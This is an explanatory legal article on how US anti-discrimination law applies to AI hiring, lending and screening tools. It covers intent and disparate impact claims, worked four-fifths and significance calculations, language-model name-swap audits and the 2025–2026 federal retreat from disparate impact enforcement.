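An applicant refused a car loan or credit card cannot use that statute. The applicant can ask a court to reject the CFPB's reading, which does not bind courts. But the Equal Credit Opportunity Act protects lenders that follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. A lender could argue that this protection covers decisions it has made since 21 July, so the applicant might persuade the court to reject the CFPB's reading and still receive nothing.

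State law may be a safer route. According to NCLC, every state except Mississippi has a statute against credit discrimination, but not all cover unintended effects. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that the state's law can cover them. State officials may also bring cases that federal agencies no longer will. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the credit statute against many lenders that are not banks, had stopped pursuing disparate impact by August 2026 (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). The next month, 14 state attorneys general promised to keep enforcing civil rights protections in housing, lending and employment (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

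### A false match on an application

Suppose the vendor in the running example also sells its face-matching software to a 200-employee warehouse, a landlord and a car-loan company. Each asks applicants for a selfie, compares it with a watchlist and rejects anyone the software flags.

A Black applicant for the warehouse job could base a Title VII claim on the difference in error rates, and the warehouse would have to prove that the check was job related and necessary. The landlord would have to justify its check under the Fair Housing Act. Both would find it hard to defend automatic rejection if an employee could catch most of the errors at little cost by comparing the photographs. The applicant for the car loan would have to rely on state law or persuade a federal court that the CFPB is wrong. But she is the only one of the three with a right under these federal statutes to be told why she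 was refused, and without it she might never learn about the false match.

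## How is discrimination by an AI system proved?

A person harmed by an AI system can try to prove intentional discrimination or, if the statute allows it, disparate impact. To prove intent, she has to show why people built, bought or kept the system. A disparate impact claim starts with the system's results. AI makes intent harder to prove, because a model can learn from data a rule that nobody wrote or wanted. But an expert can also run the same application through a model twice, changing only the race or the name, and so get evidence that is rarely available from human decision-makers.

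### When race is an input

An employer discriminates intentionally if its screening model uses each applicant's race as an input and gives Black applicants lower scores, even when the employer only wants accurate predictions. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), an employer made women pay more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court accepted the statistics but held that the policy violated Title VII, because the statute protects individuals and many women do not live as long as the average man.

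The claimant still has to show that race affected her own result. An expert can change the race field and score her again. If she now passes, race was a but-for cause of her rejection, which is enough even under Section 1981. If her score rises but she still fails, she may have a claim under Title VII, which requires only that race was a motivating factor. The employer can then avoid damages by proving that it would have rejected her anyway.

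The law is less clear when a developer uses race to reduce a disparity. Chien and colleagues report that some scholars consider race-aware systems unlawful, while others accept them with safeguards. Checking a finished model's results by race is the safest use, because it does not change how the model treats anyone. Adding points to Black applicants' scores is the riskiest, and the 1991 Act forbids it for employment tests. Using racial data to choose between two models is harder to classify when both models score everyone by the same rule and do not use race as an input.

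### When someone chooses a proxy because it tracks race

An employer cannot escape liability by using postcode as a deliberate substitute for race. Even opponents of disparate-impact liability accept this. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, argues that a neutral measure is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. Its main concern is measures that favour minorities, but the same reasoning also protects minorities.

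Whether an input is lawful can depend on why someone chose it. In *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993), a company fired a 62-year-old man a few weeks before he would have qualified for a pension. The Supreme Court held that firing him to avoid paying his pension, which depended on years of service rather than age, was not in itself age discrimination. But the Court left open a claim against an employer that targets people close to a pension because it assumes they are old.

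A shop might score applicants by ZIP code because people with long commutes tend to leave sooner. If the preferred ZIP codes are mostly white, that does not prove the shop intended to discriminate. The plaintiff would have a much stronger case if emails showed that managers wanted fewer Black staff, or if the developer had rejected using actual travel times, which predict departures better than ZIP codes do.

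Often nobody chooses the proxy. A model with hundreds of inputs may learn that some combination of college, ZIP code and hobbies predicts whom the company used to hire, and that combination may closely track race. On the usual view, this is intentional discrimination only if someone knew that the combination tracked race and used it for that reason.

### When the user learns of a disparity and keeps the system

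Suppose an audit shows an employer that its model rejects Black applicants more often than white ones, and the employer keeps the model because it saves money. Under *Feeney*, this is probably not intentional discrimination, because intent requires wanting the disparity, not just knowing about it. Keeping the model can still be evidence of intent, and the Office of Legal Counsel accepts that someone who refuses an alternative with no downside is more likely to have wanted the disparity. If a vendor offered a free update that narrowed the gap without losing accuracy, and the employer refused it, the offer would therefore be important evidence in a lawsuit.

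An employer can also be liable for how it responds to a disparity. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than others. Firefighters who had expected promotion sued, and the Supreme Court held that the city had intentionally discriminated against them. The city could discard the results because of race only if it had strong evidence that keeping them would have made it liable for disparate impact. The Court also said that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to make it fair to everyone. An employer is therefore safer checking a model for disparities before using it than cancelling a shortlist afterwards.

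### When only the name changes

A language model may recommend an interview for a candidate with a typically white name and reject the same CV under a typically Black name. A manager who did this would clearly be discriminating intentionally. No federal appeals court appears to have decided whether the discrimination is also intentional when a model does it without anyone at the company knowing.

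The argument that a model's reaction to names is intentional discrimination starts from Title VII's text, which forbids an employer to reject someone "because of" race. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court explained that one tests for causation by changing one fact and seeing whether the outcome changes, as the name test does. An employer that lets a model reject applicants has also adopted the model's decisions as its own. The counter-argument is that causation is only part of intentional discrimination, and that the employers in *Bostock* knew why they were dismissing people. On this view, an employer that did not know its model reacted to names, and did not want it to, has caused at most a disparate impact.

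The employer can also dispute what the test measured. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) points out that names convey education, income and citizenship as well as race, and that a model can give different answers to identical requests. A single changed answer therefore proves little. An expert would need to repeat the test with many names and CVs, and measure how often the answer changes when the request stays the same.

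### Whose intent counts

Courts attribute intent to people, and a company is responsible for what its staff intend in their work. If an AI system learned the disputed rule from data, the plaintiff would look for intent among the developers who chose the training data, the managers who chose the model, and anyone who kept using it after finding out what it did.

An older doctrine covers decisions made by an unbiased person under the influence of a biased one. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), a personnel officer dismissed an army reservist after relying on accusations from supervisors who resented his military service. The Supreme Court held that the hospital could be liable even though the officer had no such motive. A model trained on biased managers' past decisions resembles that officer because it passes on their bias. But *Staub* required the supervisors to have intended the dismissal.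 Managers who rejected Black applicants ten years ago did not intend the rejection of someone who applied last week, so a court would have to extend the doctrine.

The claimant has a much stronger case once the employer learns that the model treats applicants differently based on their names. An employer that knowingly keeps a model that favors white names is keeping a rule that treats individuals differently because of race. There is a good argument that this is intentional discrimination, whatever the employer's reason for keeping the model. In *Feeney*, by contrast, the legislature kept a rule that treated every veteran alike and happened to harm women.

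### Disparate impact in three steps

In a Title VII case about a disparity, the court first considers whether a particular practice caused the disparity, then whether the employer can justify that practice, and finally whether the employer refused a less discriminatory alternative.

*Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989) shows why the claimant must identify a practice. At some Alaskan salmon canneries, most of the unskilled workers were nonwhite and most of the better-paid workers were white. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this disparity was not enough, because it did not show which hiring practice, if any, had caused it. In 1991 Congress overturned the part of the decision that required the claimant to disprove the employer's justification, but kept the rule on causation.

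The right comparison for an AI screening tool is normally between the people it assessed, rather than between the employer's staff and the local population. An employer also can't excuse a biased screening stage by hiring more minority applicants later. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), Black employees passed a state agency's written exam at about 68% of the white rate, but the agency then promoted a larger share of its Black candidates than of its white ones. The Supreme Court let the Black employees who had failed the exam continue their suit because the balanced final result didn't help them.

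### A pass rate of 50% against 35%

Suppose a tool scores applicants for a job and passes everyone above a cutoff. It passes 300 of 600 white applicants (50%) and 105 of 300 Black applicants (35%). Dividing 35 by 50 gives a ratio of 0.70.

Federal agencies have used a rule of thumb for such ratios since 1978, when they adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under this four-fifths guideline (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), agencies generally treat a pass rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The tool falls below that threshold and would have had to pass 120 Black applicants, or 40%, to meet it.

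The ratio does not show whether the gap could be due to chance, so courts also look at statistical significance. The tool passed 405 of 900 applicants overall, or 45%. If race made no difference, the standard deviation of the gap between the two pass rates would be √(0.45 × 0.55 × (1/600 + 1/300)), or about 3.5 percentage points. The actual gap of 15 points is about 4.3 standard deviations. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that big, in either direction, about once in 50,000 tries. In 1977 the Supreme Court indicated that a difference of more than two or three standard deviations is suspicious.

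The two tests can give different results. If the tool had passed 10 of 20 white applicants and 7 of 20 Black applicants, the ratio would still be 0.70, but the gap would be less than one standard deviation. If a large employer passed 3,000 of 6,000 white applicants and 1,350 of 3,000 Black applicants, the ratio would be 0.90, but the gap would be about 4.5 standard deviations. The guideline warns against relying on small numbers, and it allows smaller differences to count if they are significant "in both statistical and practical terms".

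The guideline works especially badly for a tool that rejects few people. Suppose the face-matching software wrongly flags 40 in 10,000 Black applicants and 10 in 10,000 white applicants. The pass rates are 99.6% and 99.9%, a ratio of more than 0.99, although Black applicants are four times as likely to lose the job because of a false match. The warehouse applicant would have to rely on statistical significance instead. With 1,000 applicants of each race, the expected gap is only about 1.3 standard deviations, so she might need the vendor's test results or data from many employers.

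A selection rate below the four-fifths threshold helps with only the first step of a disparate impact claim, where the claimant must also show that the tool caused the gap. It does not establish that the employer broke the law. In *Ricci*, minority candidates passed at about half the white rate, but the Court held that this was far from strong evidence that the city would have lost a disparate impact case. The EEOC called the four-fifths guideline "merely a rule of thumb" in *Title VII and AI* (2023), its advice on hiring software. It withdrew the advice from its website in January 2025.

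The agencies are now abandoning the Uniform Guidelines. The federal personnel office removed references to them from its hiring rules on 31 July 2026, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. The EEOC aimed to rescind its interpretive parts in November, effective January 2027, though the National Law Review notes that other agencies could keep applying theirs. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. No final rule appears to have followed. Rescinding the guidelines would not change Title VII, and judges could still consider the same ratios and significance tests.

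### Justifying the tool

At the second step, the employer has to show that the score is related to the job. The traditional method is a validation study, which checks whether people with higher scores perform better at work. A model that predicts whom managers used to hire may fail this test, because people who resemble past recruits don't necessarily do the job well. The employer may also have to justify the cutoff. For example, even if typing speed is relevant to an office job, the employer may have to explain why it requires 90 words a minute.

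The Office of Legal Counsel would make this step much easier for employers. In its view, aptitude tests and background checks are presumed to be job related, and an employer only has to show that a practice is a rational way to serve a valid purpose. Courts have not adopted that standard for Title VII, and whether the Constitution requires it is a separate dispute.

### A second cutoff

Suppose the employer proves that its score predicts performance. The claimant's expert then finds a lower cutoff that passes another 30 white and 30 Black applicants. Evidence from past recruits suggests that half of these 60 people would do the job well. The lower cutoff would therefore correct 30 wrong rejections and add 30 wrong passes, leaving the total number of mistakes unchanged. The expert also builds a version of the tool that weights the same inputs differently. This version is as accurate as the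 original and passes the same total number of people.

| Version | White applicants passed, of 600 | Black applicants passed, of 300 | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original cutoff | 300 (50%) | 105 (35%) | 0.70 | 15 points |
| Lower cutoff | 330 (55%) | 135 (45%) | 0.82 | 10 points |
| New weights | 285 (47.5%) | 120 (40%) | 0.84 | 7.5 points |

Both alternatives apply one rule to everyone, so neither uses the separate racial cutoffs that the 1991 Act forbids. Neither removes the disparity, but the claimant only has to show that it would be smaller. The employer's best reply to the lower cutoff is the cost of interviewing 60 more people. *Wards Cove* allowed courts to consider cost and other burdens in deciding whether an alternative is equally effective. The cost argument does not work against the new weights. If the employer knows about the version with the new weights and has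 no good reason for refusing to adopt it, the claimant should win.

In real cases, an employer usually doesn't know how the people it rejected would have performed, so it is hard to estimate how accurate a lower cutoff would be. However, Chien and colleagues explain that many different models can have nearly the same accuracy but produce different racial gaps, which computer scientists call the Rashomon effect. This suggests that a less discriminatory model will often exist, but there is no efficient method of finding it, and the claimant may need the employer's training data to search for it.

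### The same disparity in four organisations

Suppose an employer uses such a tool to shortlist applicants, a restaurant to accept bookings, a hospital with federal funding to choose patients for a rehabilitation programme, and a city to award home repair grants. In all four cases, the tool passes 50% of white people and 35% of Black people, as in the original result.

Statistics on an AI tool's results help job applicants most. In a disparate impact claim under Title VII, statistics showing a gap between groups are enough for the first step, provided that the tool caused the gap. The employer must then justify the tool. The applicant wins if the employer cannot do so, or if she proves that the employer refused a less discriminatory alternative that would have met its needs. She does not have to prove that anyone intended to discriminate.

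Courts have not settled whether Title II allows disparate impact claims, so the restaurant's customer can make the same argument only in a court that accepts them. In other courts, and under Section 1981, she must prove intent, and her figures are only evidence of it. She would want to add evidence about the people involved, such as a manager who overrode the tool for white customers but not for Black ones.

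The hospital's patient cannot win a Title VI suit with the figures alone, but they can support a claim of intentional discrimination if other evidence also suggests intent. The health department's Title VI rules stopped forbidding unintended discriminatory effects in July 2026.

The resident who wants a grant faces the same difficulty under the Equal Protection Clause. *Arlington Heights* lets her use the figures as evidence of intent, but *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987) shows that they may not be enough to prove it. Warren McCleskey, a Black man whom Georgia had sentenced to death for killing a white police officer, relied on a study of more than 2,000 murder cases. After allowing for many other factors, the study found that defendants were 4.3 times as likely to receive a death sentence if the victim was white. The Supreme Court assumed that the study was valid but ruled against him 5–4 because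 he had not proved that the decision-makers in his own case had a discriminatory purpose.

The Court relied partly on the fact that many separate juries and prosecutors had produced the pattern. The resident can argue that her case is different because the city uses one program with one set of rules to decide every grant application. That makes it easier to show what caused the gap, but she would still need evidence that city officials wanted it. If the city used the tool to hire staff, Title VII would apply and she would not need that evidence.

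### Which way language models lean in hiring

Economists test human employers for discrimination by sending them matched applications that differ only in the applicant's name, and researchers have used the same method on language models. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) used about 6,000 real US advertisements for entry-level jobs. For each advertisement, they created four pairs of candidates. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. The researchers told 14 models to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no on whether to offer a candidate a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs.

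The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 from 2023, favoured white names. It chose only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443, a difference of 2.12 percentage points. A large field experiment with human recruiters at Fortune 500 companies had found a gap of 1.6 points. Of the 13 models released from 2024 to April 2026, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear difference. In a similar comparison by gender, which covered 13 of the models, GPT-3.5 favoured men, ten models favoured women by up to 5.80 points, and two showed no clear difference.

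These findings matter legally because Title VII also protects white people and men. The Supreme Court held in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) that members of a majority group do not have to meet a higher standard to prove intentional discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that disparate impact law must also protect majority groups. An employer that chose a model because it was known not to disadvantage Black applicants could therefore face a claim from a white applicant.

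The direction of bias also depends on what researchers ask the model to do. Keita and colleagues gave five models 2,484 realistic CVs, each in 12 versions that varied by gender and by racial or ethnic group. Every model gave the male versions higher average salary estimates, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Some of that gap arose because the researchers had described the men in terms such as "decisive" and the women in terms such as "empathetic". In a smaller test with identical descriptions, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in some models. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same CV, and rated her as better qualified, but recommended paying her less.

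Context can also change the result. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which realistic details about the employer produced gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports bias in the opposite direction after changes to the wording of the job advertisement. Emphasising qualities such as assertiveness lowered women's scores, and language that hinted at excluding outsiders lowered the scores of non-white candidates. An employer therefore can't assume that a model is fair, or biased in a particular direction, just because a published audit found that it was.

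### What a published audit does not prove

An audit that changes only a name is good evidence about what caused a model's answer. But a rejected applicant has to challenge the practice the employer used, and the employer may have chosen another version of the model, written different instructions or asked staff to review the answers. She would need to repeat the test on the system as it was when she applied, which may be impossible if the vendor has since updated it.

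A gap may also be too small to prove discrimination. If a model recommended 20% of white candidates and 17% of Black candidates, the 3-point gap would match the largest racial gap that Gao and colleagues found, but the ratio would be 0.85, above the four-fifths threshold. With thousands of test pairs, even a small gap can be statistically significant. Chien and colleagues note that courts generally also want practical significance, and often expect a regression analysis, which estimates the disparity among real applicants after allowing for legitimate factors such as experience.

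Academic audits also tend to stop at the first step of a disparate impact case. They rarely examine whether the employer had a good reason for the practice or whether an equally effective system would produce a smaller disparity. They usually test each model on its own, whereas a real decision may depend on several in sequence. A tenant-screening score can include a credit score that already reflects earlier discrimination, and the claimant then has to work out how much of the disparity each system caused.

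A regulator with access to a company's records can investigate discrimination that customers could not prove or rule out by comparing their own results. After customers complained in 2019 that Apple's credit card gave women lower limits than men, New York's financial regulator obtained the issuing bank's records. The bank identified the factors behind each decision customers had complained about, such as income and missed payments, and the regulator's regression analysis found no unlawful discrimination.

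### Secret models and missing data

A private claimant usually sees the other side's records only after the judge refuses to dismiss her case. To get that far, she has to describe a specific practice and give plausible reasons to think it caused a disparity, which is difficult if she has never seen the model or doesn't know that the company used one. The *State Farm* plaintiffs used a survey to get past this stage, and Louis knew her SafeRent score.

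A judge can order a company to disclose its model's code or data, even if they are trade secrets, to the claimant's lawyers and experts on condition that they keep the material confidential. Chien and colleagues found that records were often incomplete because companies had documented their systems badly or withheld material strategically. An expert who has only some years of data, or an old version of the code, may reach a different conclusion from one who has everything.

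Even complete records may not include race. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act generally bars lenders from asking applicants their race, except for mortgages, where federal law requires lenders to report it. Plaintiffs who sued Navy Federal Credit Union in 2023 over its mortgage decisions could cite research based on those public reports. In 2007, the insurer Allstate settled a claim that its pricing was racially discriminatory, but it had no record of its customers' race, so it could not identify and notify the people entitled to benefit.

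Investigators can estimate race from surnames and addresses, as Meta does under its housing settlement, but mistakes in the estimates change the measured gap between groups. Suppose the estimates in the hiring example label 60 of the 300 Black applicants as white and 60 white applicants as Black. If these mistakes are unrelated to the scores, the apparent pass rates become 48.5% for white applicants and 38% for Black applicants, and the ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.78. If the true ratio were closer to four-fifths, the same number of mistakes could push the apparent ratio above that threshold. Mistakes that are related to the scores, for example because both depend on neighbourhood, could make the gap look larger or smaller than it is.

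The federal government is also about to collect less workforce data. On 8 December 2026 the EEOC voted two to one to stop requiring large companies to report the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers each year, as they had since 1966. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) quotes the dissenting commissioner, Kalpana Kotagal, as saying that erasing the data would make discrimination "harder to prove". The chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that companies had misused the figures to favour some groups, and that the agency could still subpoena data during an investigation.

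The reports could not have proved a case against a screening tool, because they counted employees and not the applicants the tool rejected. The EEOC used them mainly to help decide which employers to investigate. The agency can use a subpoena instead only after it has found another reason to investigate an employer, and people rejected by software often have no evidence to give the agency.

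## Can businesses still be liable for effects they did not intend?

Yes. Title VII still contains its disparate impact provisions, the Supreme Court has not overruled *Griggs* or *Inclusive Communities*, and rejected job applicants and tenants can still sue. But federal agencies have largely stopped bringing disparate impact cases, and in June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argued that the Constitution allows only a much narrower form of liability. If an employer corrects a racial disparity in its software, people who lose out from the change could also sue it for intentional discrimination.

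### The federal retreat

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281 in April 2025. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, the order directed agencies to "eliminate" disparate impact liability from civil rights enforcement and called the doctrine "wholly inconsistent" with the Constitution. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* quotes an objection to "a near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination when outcomes differ between groups. The order could change what agencies enforced, but only Congress can amend the statutes.

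About a month later, the EEOC dropped its pending disparate impact cases and withdrew funding from state agencies that brought similar claims, according to Epstein Becker Green. In September it told its staff to close charges that alleged only disparate impact. Its June 2026 enforcement plan prioritizes intentional discrimination, which the agency considers inherently more serious. Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democratic appointee, objected that employers were increasingly using AI tools that can contain "inherent biases". AI models are often biased without anyone intending it, so an agency that looks only for intent will miss many of these cases.

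In February 2026, the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Office of Legal Counsel whether Title VII's disparate impact provisions were constitutional as the agency interpreted them. On 9 June the office answered that they were not. The EEOC has since rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, on 6 July according to the law firm Ogletree. It also announced on 29 October that its commissioners had voted the day before to rescind 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records. The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate impact cases in August, arguing that they exceeded its authority and effectively required companies to make decisions based on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

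### The argument of the June 2026 opinion

The Office of Legal Counsel started from *Davis* and *Feeney*, under which the Constitution guarantees equal treatment, not equal results. It argued that liability for unintended effects pushes employers away from equal treatment. An employer that fears a lawsuit over a racial gap has a reason to track the race of the people it selects and to change its decisions until the gap closes. The law professor Gail Heriot had argued in *Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Makes Almost Everything Presumptively Illegal* (2020) that it is hard to find a real job qualification without a disparate impact on some group. If she is right, almost any requirement creates this pressure. Congress may not order employers to discriminate by race, and the office concluded that Congress may not pressure them to do so either.

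The office proposed a reading of the provisions that would avoid a constitutional problem, rather than asking courts to strike them down. Government lawyers try to read statutes this way when the words allow it. Under the office's reading, a disparity would count only as evidence, and an employer would be liable only if the circumstances strongly suggested that it had discriminated on purpose. The office took this test from *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court adopted it for the Voting Rights Act's ban on electoral rules with discriminatory results.

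This reading would change all three steps of a worker's claim. Her first court filing would have to give specific facts showing that the practice caused the gap. The employer could then justify the practice by showing that it was "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. Courts would presume that aptitude tests, background checks, college entrance scores and high school graduation requirements were job related. Any alternative the worker proposed would have to work equally well at no greater cost, and the employer would win if the alternative's cost or effectiveness were reasonably debatable. The office also rejected the Uniform Guidelines' rules on validation studies, which require 19 to 34 "essential" items of documentation, depending on the type of study.

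Suppose a company's CV-scoring model gives extra points to applicants who mention rowing, because many past recruits rowed, and this puts Black applicants for a warehouse job at a disadvantage. Under the 1991 Act, the company has to prove that the preference is related to warehouse work. Under the office's test, the company could answer that the model helps it sort thousands of applications, and an applicant would have to show that the scoring was arbitrary. She might succeed if she could isolate the points for rowing, but probably not if the model combined hundreds of weak signals.

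The office did not challenge age discrimination claims because courts treat race, but not age, as a suspect category. Similar reasoning weakens its argument about sex, which Title VII does cover. Courts give governments more room to draw distinctions by sex than by race, so the risk that employers will favour women to avoid liability is a less serious constitutional problem. A woman rejected by biased hiring software might still have a claim even if courts accepted the office's argument about race.

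### Objections from the statute and earlier cases

The office's main difficulty is the wording of the 1991 Act. The Act requires the employer to "demonstrate" that a practice is job related "for the position in question", and Title VII defines "demonstrate" as meeting the burdens of production and persuasion. Presuming that college entrance scores are job related, whatever the position, moves the burden back to the worker. Congress passed this part of the Act because *Wards Cove* had put the burden on workers. The office replied that the Act does not define "business necessity" and that "necessary" can mean merely useful. That reading of "necessary" is possible, but it does not explain why Congress also required a connection to the particular job.

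*Griggs* is also hard to reconcile with the presumption. The office's list of job-related requirements includes a high school diploma and general aptitude tests, the two requirements that Duke Power lost the case over. Although the lower courts had found no discriminatory purpose, the Office of Legal Counsel answered that there was at least a serious risk of one, because Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. Those facts are suspicious, but the Supreme Court accepted the lower courts' finding and still ruled against the company, because Congress had aimed the law at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation".

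Both sides can quote *Inclusive Communities*. Justice Kennedy's opinion upheld disparate impact liability but warned of "serious constitutional questions" if liability rested solely on a statistical disparity. He also wanted defendants to have "leeway" to explain their policies. The National Women's Law Center replies in *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the "Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability"* that the law already forbids only unjustified practices, not disparities alone.

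The NWLC also calls *Callais* irrelevant because it concerned voting and the Fifteenth Amendment. That is too confident as a prediction, since a Court that has moved one civil rights law closer to an intent requirement may do the same to another. A better argument for distinguishing Title VII is that it spells out what each side has to prove, whereas the Voting Rights Act describes discriminatory results in general terms.

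Defenders of the doctrine also deny that it pushes employers towards quotas. Duke Power could have complied by dropping its requirements for everyone, and another provision of Title VII states that employers need not give any group preferential treatment because of a racial imbalance. For example, the NWLC notes that an employer that stops using credit checks helps applicants of every race who once missed a student loan payment. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, applies the same idea to AI in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, arguing that the test for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires.

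An employer with good evidence on that point has little need for a quota. But collecting the evidence costs money, and a firm might find it cheaper to quietly adjust its numbers instead. How often this happens is unclear. The office's main example of an employer that gave in to the pressure is New Haven, whose case reached the Supreme Court in 2009.

### *Ricci* and Justice Scalia's warning

New Haven lost *Ricci v. DeStefano* because it lacked strong evidence that keeping its firefighters' exam results would have made it liable for disparate impact. The Court ruled under Title VII and expressly left open whether even strong evidence would satisfy the Equal Protection Clause.

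Justice Scalia joined the majority but wrote separately that the ruling only postponed "the evil day" when the Court would have to answer that question. He reasoned that if the federal government may not discriminate by race, it may not pass laws that make employers do so. He predicted that the "war between disparate impact and equal protection" would come sooner or later.

Scalia suggested that courts might resolve the constitutional conflict by treating disparate impact as "an evidentiary tool" for finding hidden intent, and the Office of Legal Counsel adopted this idea. But Scalia doubted that the existing provisions fitted it, because they have no defence for an employer that acted in good faith. His doubt supports the critics by suggesting that the office has added something to the statute that Congress left out. It also suggests that if the Supreme Court shares the office's constitutional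 concerns, it may find the provisions harder to uphold than the office did.

A commentary published by Reason (2026) describes the dispute as "primed for resolution" by a Court very different from the one that decided *Ricci*. Three of the five justices in the *Inclusive Communities* majority have since left.

### Who has to follow the opinion

Commentators disagree about which agencies the opinion binds. Epstein Becker Green thinks it binds only the EEOC, which asked for it, while National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) calls it binding on all federal agencies. Agencies customarily treat the office's opinions as controlling, so the second view probably better describes what they will do. The disagreement matters little because the opinion interprets only Title VII, which the EEOC enforces against private employers and the Justice Department enforces in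 court against state and local governments. The Justice Department is unlikely to reject its own lawyers' advice.

Courts owe the opinion no deference, as the law firm Jackson Walker explains in *Disparate Impact Under Fire*. In March 2026 a federal court in California rejected the office's reading of a different statute, which governs how the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is funded. Epstein Becker Green wrote in the summer that no court had yet considered the office's reading of Title VII, and no court appears to have ruled on it since.

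Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) predicts that employers will use the office's arguments when workers sue. According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026), lawyers see the opinion as preparation for asking the Supreme Court to reconsider *Griggs*. Overruling *Griggs* would not be enough to free employers from disparate impact liability, because the 1991 provisions would remain. An employer would also have to persuade the Court that the Constitution limits or invalidates those provisions.

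Private claimants and state authorities do not have to follow the opinion either, and following it does not give an employer a defense. Title VII protects employers that rely in good faith on a written opinion of the EEOC itself, so employers could gain a defense if the commissioners formally adopt the office's test.

Lawsuits can also outlast an administration. Stefanie Camfield, a lawyer interviewed by Bloomberg Government, tells clients that disputes over today's decisions are unlikely to reach court before Trump leaves office. Labour economists told the same publication that fewer new clients had asked for company-wide audits in recent years. A company that skips an audit saves money but will have less evidence to defend its software if it is later sued.

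### Correcting a model after *Students for Fair Admissions*

*Ricci* limits what a company can do when it tests its model and finds a racial gap, and *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) may limit its choices further. The Supreme Court held that Harvard and the University of North Carolina acted unlawfully by giving some applicants an advantage because of their race. It applied the Equal Protection Clause to North Carolina, a public university, and the same standard to Harvard under Title VI. The Court found that helping some applicants because of race harmed others, since places were limited. It also found that the universities' goals were too vague to measure and that their programmes had no clear end.

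The decision does not directly govern private employers that take no federal money. But Justice Gorsuch pointed out in a separate opinion that Title VI and Title VII use similar language, and the Office of Legal Counsel cites his observation.

### Dropping a biased input

Removing an input for everyone is usually the safest correction. Suppose an audit finds that most of a hiring model's racial gap comes from penalising breaks in employment, which do not predict job performance. The company has a reason unrelated to race for dropping that input, and the model still scores every applicant by the same rule. *Ricci* does not rule out fixing a test before anyone takes it. *Students for Fair Admissions* concerned decisions based partly on each applicant's race, which the corrected model would not use.

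However, the correction may not work. If a company removes postcodes, the model may get much the same information from school names, so the company has to test the new version too.

Lawyers disagree about whether a company may drop a useful input because it wants a different racial mix. The Office of Legal Counsel objects even to neutral measures meant to alter racial balance, and would treat the group whose numbers fall as victims of intentional discrimination. Justice Kennedy was more permissive in *Inclusive Communities*. He wrote that housing authorities could use race-neutral tools to encourage diversity, and that being aware of race did not by itself make their efforts unlawful.

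The office accepts that an employer can be liable for refusing an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity. Yet on the office's view, an employer that adopts the alternative because the disparity is smaller also seems to be discriminating. Courts could avoid this conflict by distinguishing between removing an unjustified barrier and aiming for particular racial proportions, but the office did not explain where it would draw that line.

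### Choosing among equally accurate models

In the earlier hiring example, a reweighted model was as accurate as the original but passed 15 more Black applicants and 15 fewer white ones. An employer that compares the two versions on old data, before any current applicant has a score, can argue that it is designing a test, as *Ricci* permits. The law professor Pauline Kim, one of the opinion's critics, has argued that developers who consider race while building a model do not necessarily treat anyone worse because of their race.

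The employer is in a weaker position if it runs both models on its current applicants, looks at the racial results and then picks one. That resembles what New Haven did. A white applicant who passed under the first model and failed under the second could argue that he lost his place because of race, and the company's own records would identify him. Evidence that the second model predicts performance better would help the company, because it would have a reason other than race for its choice.

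The Supreme Court may soon clarify how far public bodies can go with neutral changes of this kind when it decides the Montgomery County school admissions case. The lower courts in that case applied a rule from an earlier dispute over a selective school in Virginia. Somin (2026) explains in *Supreme Court Will Hear Case on "Facially Neutral" Discrimination Against Asian Students* that a challenge fails under this rule if a group's share of admitted students at least matches its share of applicants, even if there is evidence that officials wanted to reduce the group's numbers.

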